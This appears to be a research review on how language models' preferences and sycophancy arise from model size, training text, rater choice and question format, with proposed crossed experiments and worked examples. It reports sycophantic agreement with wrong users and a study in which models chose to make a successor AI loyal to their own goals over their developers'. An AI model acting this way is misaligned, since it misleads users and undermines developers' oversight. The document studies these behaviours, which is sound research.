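Yao and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. They tested 13 versions of open models with seven or eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and measured how far a user's claim shifted the probabilities as well as whether the answer changed. A model can change its answers less often simply because it was more confident before the user's claim. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%, so the correct answer leads by log 8, or about 2.1. A claim that reduces this lead by 1.5 won't change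 the answer. The same reduction would change it if the probabilities started at 60% and 20%, because the lead would be log 3, or about 1.1.

Every base model shifted towards claims in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. This looks like something a model would learn from human text, where experts are more often right. Base models rarely gave up an answer after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every post-trained version did so more often than its base model. Yang and colleagues found that base models gave way much more often, perhaps because their test used stronger rebuttals, some with arguments and citations.

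### Whether larger models are more sycophantic

Larger base models agree more with opinions stated in the prompt, but there is no consistent evidence that larger or newer finished assistants are more or less sycophantic.

The clearest evidence on base models is Canale's preregistered study of seven Qwen2.5 models. Agreement with the user's view rose from 61% at 0.5 billion parameters to 96% at 72 billion, mostly on political questions. For a base model, this may be accurate prediction rather than flattery, since larger models should make better use of clues about the speaker. The test is also narrower than its 2,000 items suggest, because they came from only 55 questions.

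Canale also measured how much further training it took to bring agreement down to 55%. The computing required grew roughly as N^0.89, where N is the number of parameters. A model 144 times as large would then need about 83 times as much computing, but 42% fewer training examples. The exponent's uncertainty range is 0.52 to 1.27, so the computing required could grow more slowly or faster than model size. Two extra runs at 72 billion parameters lowered the exponent estimate to 0.83 and needed only 128 to 256 examples each, so a strong tendency to agree can evidently be removed with little training, at least on this test.

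Other tests give conflicting results on whether sycophancy increases with model size. Among small open models that process images, *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found much less sycophancy in larger ones (r = −0.96), though the reported significance level implies that it tested only six models. Canale cites a study of similar models in which visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3% as model size increased from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters.

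Task difficulty can reverse which of two models appears more sycophantic. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 followed a wrong hint on eight of 100 hard mathematics problems, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 followed none. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 gave in 24% to 32% of the time. The paper suggests that a model has to be fairly capable to invent a plausible route to a wrong answer.

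Sycophancy varies widely between finished assistants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them 3,298 messages from invented users, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' standard opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no increase in sycophancy over time. Post-training probably matters more than model size here, though neither study isolates its effect.

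Studies may disagree partly because they test models differently. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models respond differently when a user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion, and that researchers often rely on automated judges without comparing their judgments with people's.

### Recording both preferences

Suppose raters compare answers to users who are wrong, and choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. After reading the evidence, they choose it only 20% of the time. One model gives the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Another starts evenly split and goes through strong reward training on the raters' first choices, which raises its share to 88% (the result of the earlier reward formula with β = 5). Their gaps, in percentage points, are:

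| | First choices (60%) | Considered choices (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 62% | 2 | 42 |
| Model at 88% | 28 | 68 |

If training on the raters' choices produced the first model's 62%, that model has inherited the preference its raters expressed but diverges from the one they endorse. The second model diverges from both. Researchers who recorded only the raters' first choices would find nothing wrong with the first model. If they recorded only considered choices, they couldn't tell whether the raters or the training had caused the problem.

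To measure both what people reward and what they endorse, researchers could recruit people who hold a particular belief and show them two answers of similar length and tone, one that agrees with them and one that corrects them. Participants would choose between the answers immediately. A week later, half would read reliable evidence and choose again, while the other half would choose again without it. Researchers could use the second group to estimate how many people change their choice without learning anything new. They could also have people who don't hold the belief judge the same answers, to see how much being corrected affects the choice.

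Some of the beliefs should be true, since otherwise a model could do well by contradicting everyone. Researchers would report agreement with true and false claims separately. Evidence can't settle matters of opinion, so for those they could ask participants whether they want an assistant to take their side.

Researchers could then train two reward models from the same starting model, one on raters' first choices and one on their considered choices, and use each to train an assistant. If only the assistant trained on first choices agreed with false claims, the raters' immediate preferences would be the likely cause. If both assistants did, the starting model or the training method would be a better explanation. Researchers could also record whether people want to use each assistant again and what they decide after talking to it, as Conlon and Schwardmann did.

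Some participants might still choose the comforting answer after reading the evidence. A model that gave them that answer would match both their initial preference and their considered one, even though the answer was false.

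## How to separate the effects of size, training data and questioning

Released models of different sizes usually also differ in their training text, their post-training and how well they handle the answer format, and any of these could change their apparent preferences. Comparing released models to study the effect of training data has the same problem. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *DataDecide* (2025) that off-the-shelf models vary in data, optimiser and design all at once. Models from different developers may also have similar training data. For example, Ceron and colleagues report that OLMo 3 shares seven datasets with SmolLM3 and seven with Marin 8B.

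Researchers can separate these effects with a crossed design, in which they train their own models with every combination of the factors they want to study.

### Four factors to vary

| Factor | Possible levels | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One and seven billion parameters | The effect of parameters when the text stays the same |
| Training data | Two corpora with different stances on the same questions | Whether preferences follow the text |
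| Training stage | Base model, after fine-tuning, after preference training | When a preference appears and whether it survives later training |
| Elicitation | Free text, forced choice in both orders, probability of each answer | How far the result depends on the questioning |

If two models differ only in their training text, and their answers differ in the same direction as the documents, the text must have caused the difference. Inheritance also requires each model's answers to be close to the stances in its own corpus. To test inheritance from raters, researchers would train copies of one base model on preference comparisons made by different groups of people.

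It is hard to change the stances in a corpus without changing anything else. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares small models trained on an encyclopedia with others trained on a mixture that includes dialogue and speech to children. The two corpora have the same number of words, but the average document has 1,089 words in the encyclopedia and 8.6 in the mixture. A difference between the models could therefore come from document length. To test how training data affects values, it would be safer to replace only the documents on a few chosen questions with versions that argue the opposite.

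Model size can also be confounded with the amount of training data. Magnusson and colleagues used 100 training tokens per parameter, which is sensible for their purpose but means that their larger models also trained on more text. An experiment to isolate the effect of size would train every model on the same tokens.

The question format also has to work for models of every size. Multiple-choice questions work poorly with models as small as GPT-2, which could make preferences appear to change with size when they don't. Researchers can include multiple-choice examples in base training, or compare the probabilities a model gives to each answer as a continuation of the text.

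### Changing the text a model learns from

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size, each containing left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. They then scored the models on the Political Compass Test, whose two scales run from −10 to 10.

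The models generally moved in the direction of the text. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, where lower scores are more liberal. Most shifts were much smaller, and training for longer or on more partisan text didn't push the model to the extremes. The experiment shows that text can influence a model's opinions, but it can't show whether the model ends up matching the text, because the researchers didn't measure the text's stances on the same questions. Both models had already finished their original training, which may have limited how far they moved.

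In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text used throughout base training and compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each version was trained on about 550 billion tokens, and they differed mainly in their training text about AI systems. The researchers trained one version on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

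The models then had to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
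| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The last column is a stricter test, because the synthetic documents included thousands about situations like those in each question in the first column. The fall from 40% to 6% shows that the model applied what it had read to situations the documents didn't cover.

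These results are strong evidence that training text changes a model's preferences, but weaker evidence that those preferences match the ones in the text. A model that copied the stance of the added documents would have chosen the misaligned action almost every time after training on documents about badly behaved AIs, but the rate rose by only six percentage points. Those documents were also written by other language models, so they aren't a human baseline. The comparison between ordinary and filtered text is more relevant to human influence, since people wrote most web text. To test for a match there, researchers would need to know what share of that text shows AIs behaving badly.

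The study also shows why training stage should be a separate factor. All four versions went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. Afterwards, under a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs was also less misaligned than the ordinary one at this stage, but it had been more misaligned as a base model. Testing only the finished assistants would have wrongly suggested that this text made the base model less misaligned.

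Tice and colleagues found that adding synthetic documents only in the last 1% of base training changed the base models' answers more than spreading ten times as many across the whole run. They used only one model size and one random seed (which sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data), so they couldn't measure how these effects vary with size or between training runs.

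### Models trained on old text

Text from another period offers a larger contrast in values. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and GPT-5.5 judge situations adapted from old opinion polls, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household. They used the answers to study how people today view the past. They caution that the two models also differ in size, training and style, so the date of the text alone can't be assumed to explain a difference between them.

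A better comparison is with talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same architecture as talkie and was trained on the same number of tokens, but from the modern web. The match isn't perfect, because *Introducing talkie* reports that talkie scores lower than the web model on standard tests. Errors in talkie's scanned training text may be part of the reason. If the two models disagree about married women's work, the most likely cause is the date of their training text, but talkie may also have interpreted the question less accurately.

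Researchers could compare both models' answers with the public's answers to Gallup's 1936 question about married women's work. But talkie might match its corpus without matching the public of its time, since the people who published books and newspapers weren't typical of the population.

Most other historical models come from different teams and corpora, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. The one in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), for example, has 7.24 billion parameters and an earlier cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) compares two models, with 107 million and 349 million parameters, both trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", both wrote newspaper columns that reproduced the prejudices of the time. The smaller model used the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, while the larger one imitated a demographic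 analysis and invented the statistics. A single continuation from each model is very weak evidence, but it suggests that size can change how a model expresses an inherited prejudice.

### Changing the raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied who supplied the ratings. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained copies of seven models, with one to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. They compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, but did not compare the two countries.

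The choice of raters had a small but measurable effect on the models' answers. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave answers that scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about the same size. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points.

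This doesn't establish that each model adopted its raters' preferences, because GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models' answers. Testing for inheritance would require new members of each group to judge those answers. If the models inherited their raters' preferences, the model trained on women's ratings should agree with women more than the model trained on men's ratings does.

The way the researchers handled disagreement among raters had more than twice the effect of the raters' gender. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the original models, while training on the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158, a difference of 0.084. Researchers who compare rater groups from separate studies could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in values.

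### A worked example

Suppose researchers train 12 base models, using two corpora, two sizes and three random seeds for each combination. The corpora differ only in their documents on three questions. Each model answers the questions in free text and as a forced choice, with both orders of the options averaged. These invented figures are the percentages in favour, averaged over the seeds:

| | Ban cars from the centre | Lower the voting age | Close zoos |
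|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in Corpus 1 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Documents in Corpus 2 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| **Free text** | | | |
| Small model, Corpus 1 | 70 | 62 | 61 |
| Small model, Corpus 2 | 46 | 44 | 61 |
| Large model, Corpus 1 | 78 | 80 | 62 |
| Large model, Corpus 2 | 42 | 66 | 60 |
| **Forced choice** | | | |
| Small model, Corpus 1 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Small model, Corpus 2 | 48 | 46 | 52 |
| Large model, Corpus 1 | 76 | 78 | 60 |
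| Large model, Corpus 2 | 44 | 66 | 62 |

The data effect is the average difference between models trained on Corpus 1 and otherwise identical models trained on Corpus 2. For the car question in free text, the difference is 70 − 46 = 24 points for the small models and 78 − 42 = 36 for the large ones. In the forced-choice format, the differences are 12 and 32, so the average of all four is 26 points. The size and format effects are calculated the same way.

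The interaction between data and size is the data effect in large models minus the data effect in small ones. For cars, that is (36 + 32)/2 − (24 + 12)/2 = 16 points.

| Effect, in percentage points | Cars | Voting age | Zoos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (Corpus 1 minus Corpus 2) | 26 | 14.5 | −0.5 |
| Size (large minus small) | 4 | 19.5 | 5 |
| Interaction of data and size | 16 | −3 | 1 |
| Format (free text minus forced choice) | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
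| Size effect in free text alone | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Size effect in forced choice alone | 6 | 19 | 10 |

On the car question, the models inherit the preferences in their training data. The average effect of size is only four points because the effects for the two corpora partly cancel out. Larger models trained on Corpus 1 favour the ban more than smaller ones do, and larger models trained on Corpus 2 favour it less, so both move closer to the views in their own documents. In free text, both large models are within two points of their corpora.

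On the voting age, the large models diverge from their corpora. In free text, their support for lowering it is 20 and 26 points above the level in their training documents, and the gaps are similar in the forced-choice format. A mistake in grading the documents couldn't explain why the gap grows with size, because the small and large models were trained on the same text. The models still inherit part of their preference from the corpus, since changing the corpus moves the large models' answers by 13 points on average. If 73% of the public wants a lower voting age, the large models' divergence from their corpora has moved them towards public opinion.

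The zoo result is an artefact. Support seems to rise by 10 points with model size in the forced-choice format but doesn't change in free text. Small models' tendency to choose particular answer letters regardless of content would produce this pattern, even after averaging over both answer orders. The overall size effect of five points is the average of the false 10-point rise and the lack of change in free text.

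Differences between seeds show how much of these effects could be chance. If the three models in each combination vary with a standard deviation of three points, the standard error is about 1.7 points for the data and size effects and 3.5 for their interaction. The 16-point interaction for cars is then clearly more than noise, but the −3-point interaction for the voting age could easily be noise. Asking each model more questions wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, which comes from having only 12 training runs.

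The full experiment would repeat these measurements after each stage of post-training. If all the models received the same post-training and the data effect for cars fell from 26 points to five, most of the influence of the pre-training text would have disappeared.

### Systematic error and inconsistency

A model can differ from people because it leans consistently to one side or because its answers change with the wording. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two kinds of error for tasks with correct answers. One of their formulas is

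average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + average of ‖f̄ − f‖²,

where y is the correct answer, f is the model's probabilities on one attempt and f̄ is their average over all attempts. The double bars with a square mean the sum of squared differences over the options. The first term on the right is the squared bias, or systematic error, and the second is the variance, or inconsistency.

To apply this to preferences, researchers can use the distribution of human answers as y and treat each wording of a question as one attempt. They should calculate f from many answers to the same wording. If they used single answers, a model that perfectly reproduced a 60/40 split among people would have a variance of 0.48 despite making no error.

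Suppose 45% of the public says yes, and two models answer four wordings of the question:

| | Yes under each wording | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% | 65% | 0.080 | 0.025 | 0.105 |
| Model B | 25%, 35%, 55%, 65% | 45% | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Only Model A diverges from the public. Model B has no consistent lean, but a study that used only the fourth wording would place it 20 points above the public.

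Hägele and colleagues mostly report the share of the error that comes from variance. In Qwen3 models answering MMLU questions, this share fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, with a fair amount of noise. The share can rise even when larger models are more consistent. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.04 to 0.01 and variance from 0.02 to 0.01, the share rises from a third to a half.

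They also divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the developers intended. The human baselines allow a similar division. In the original car example, the base model's 18-point gap from the public is the sum of a −2-point gap between the model and its corpus and a 20-point gap between the corpus and the public.

### How closely a perfect model could match people

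The study of German parliamentary debates compared the gap between models and people with the gap between two halves of the human sample. Researchers can do the same for a survey by splitting the respondents at random many times and averaging the distance between the halves. This average is called a noise ceiling, although it serves as a lower limit when the measure is a distance.

If 1,000 respondents, 45% of whom say yes, are split at random into two halves, the share saying yes will differ between the halves by about 2.5 percentage points on average. If the share in 500 answers from a model also differs from one half's by about 2.5 points, the model is as close to that half as the other half is. Both comparisons should use the same number of answers, because smaller samples produce larger differences by chance.

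For a correlation across questions, let r be the correlation between the two halves. The full sample is more reliable than either half, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates its reliability as

R = 2r / (1 + r).

The highest expected correlation between people and a model with no noise of its own is √R. If r is 0.80, R is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.94, so a model that correlates with people at 0.90 is close to the ceiling.

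The ceiling can be low when few people rate each item. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues studied, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An average of 3.1 people rated each answer. If we treat 0.38 as the reliability of one rater, the general form of the same formula, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r) for k raters, gives a reliability of 0.65 for three raters and 0.86 for ten. So a reliable rater baseline for individual answers would need about ten people from each group.

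Splitting the human sample in half reveals only random noise, because both halves answer the same questionnaire and any effect of its wording is the same in each. Researchers should therefore give people the same question formats as the models, with some people answering in free text and others making a forced choice.

### What open models already provide

Several groups have published models together with their training data, but each of these suites lacks at least one part of the design.

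| Suite | Training text | Parameters | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues | 25 corpora | 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion | None |
| Pythia | The Pile, with and without duplicates | Several sizes, up to 12 billion | None |
| OLMo 3 | One main recipe | 7 and 32 billion | Several stages |
| Tice and colleagues | Four main versions | 6.9 billion | Fine-tuning and preference training |
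| talkie | Pre-1930 text or modern web text | 13 billion | A conversational version of the older model |

The suite from Magnusson and colleagues comes closest, with 1,050 models, three random seeds and more than 30,000 checkpoints. Researchers could ask these models value questions without training new ones. They could also separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text by comparing checkpoints. For example, a 150-million-parameter model finishes training after about 15 billion tokens, so they could compare it with the one-billion-parameter model after the same number of tokens. This comparison is imperfect because the larger model is only partway through its planned training at that point.

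The main weakness for studying values is that the 25 corpora differ mostly in their sources and quality filters. Ceron and colleagues found that large web corpora take very similar positions on political issues, so swapping one for another may barely change the stances in a model's training data. Comparing the versions of one corpus with and without Reddit might be more useful. The models are also small, so conclusions about them may not hold for larger ones. In about 80% of comparisons between two corpora, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at one billion, but that result concerns skills rather than values.

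New training runs could fill these gaps. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a chip used to train AI models. The worked example needs 12 models, each with either 1 billion or 6.9 billion parameters and all trained on the same amount of text. If computing time is proportional to model size, training them would take about 137,000 H100 hours.

A version that needs less compute would train one base model of each size on shared text, then copy each model near the end of training and give the copies different documents. The shared training would take about 23,000 hours, and the copies would add little. But documents seen late in training can have an unusually large effect, so this version would probably overstate the influence of ordinary pre-training text. Changing the random seed would also affect only the final stretch of training, so the experiment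 would miss differences that arise earlier.
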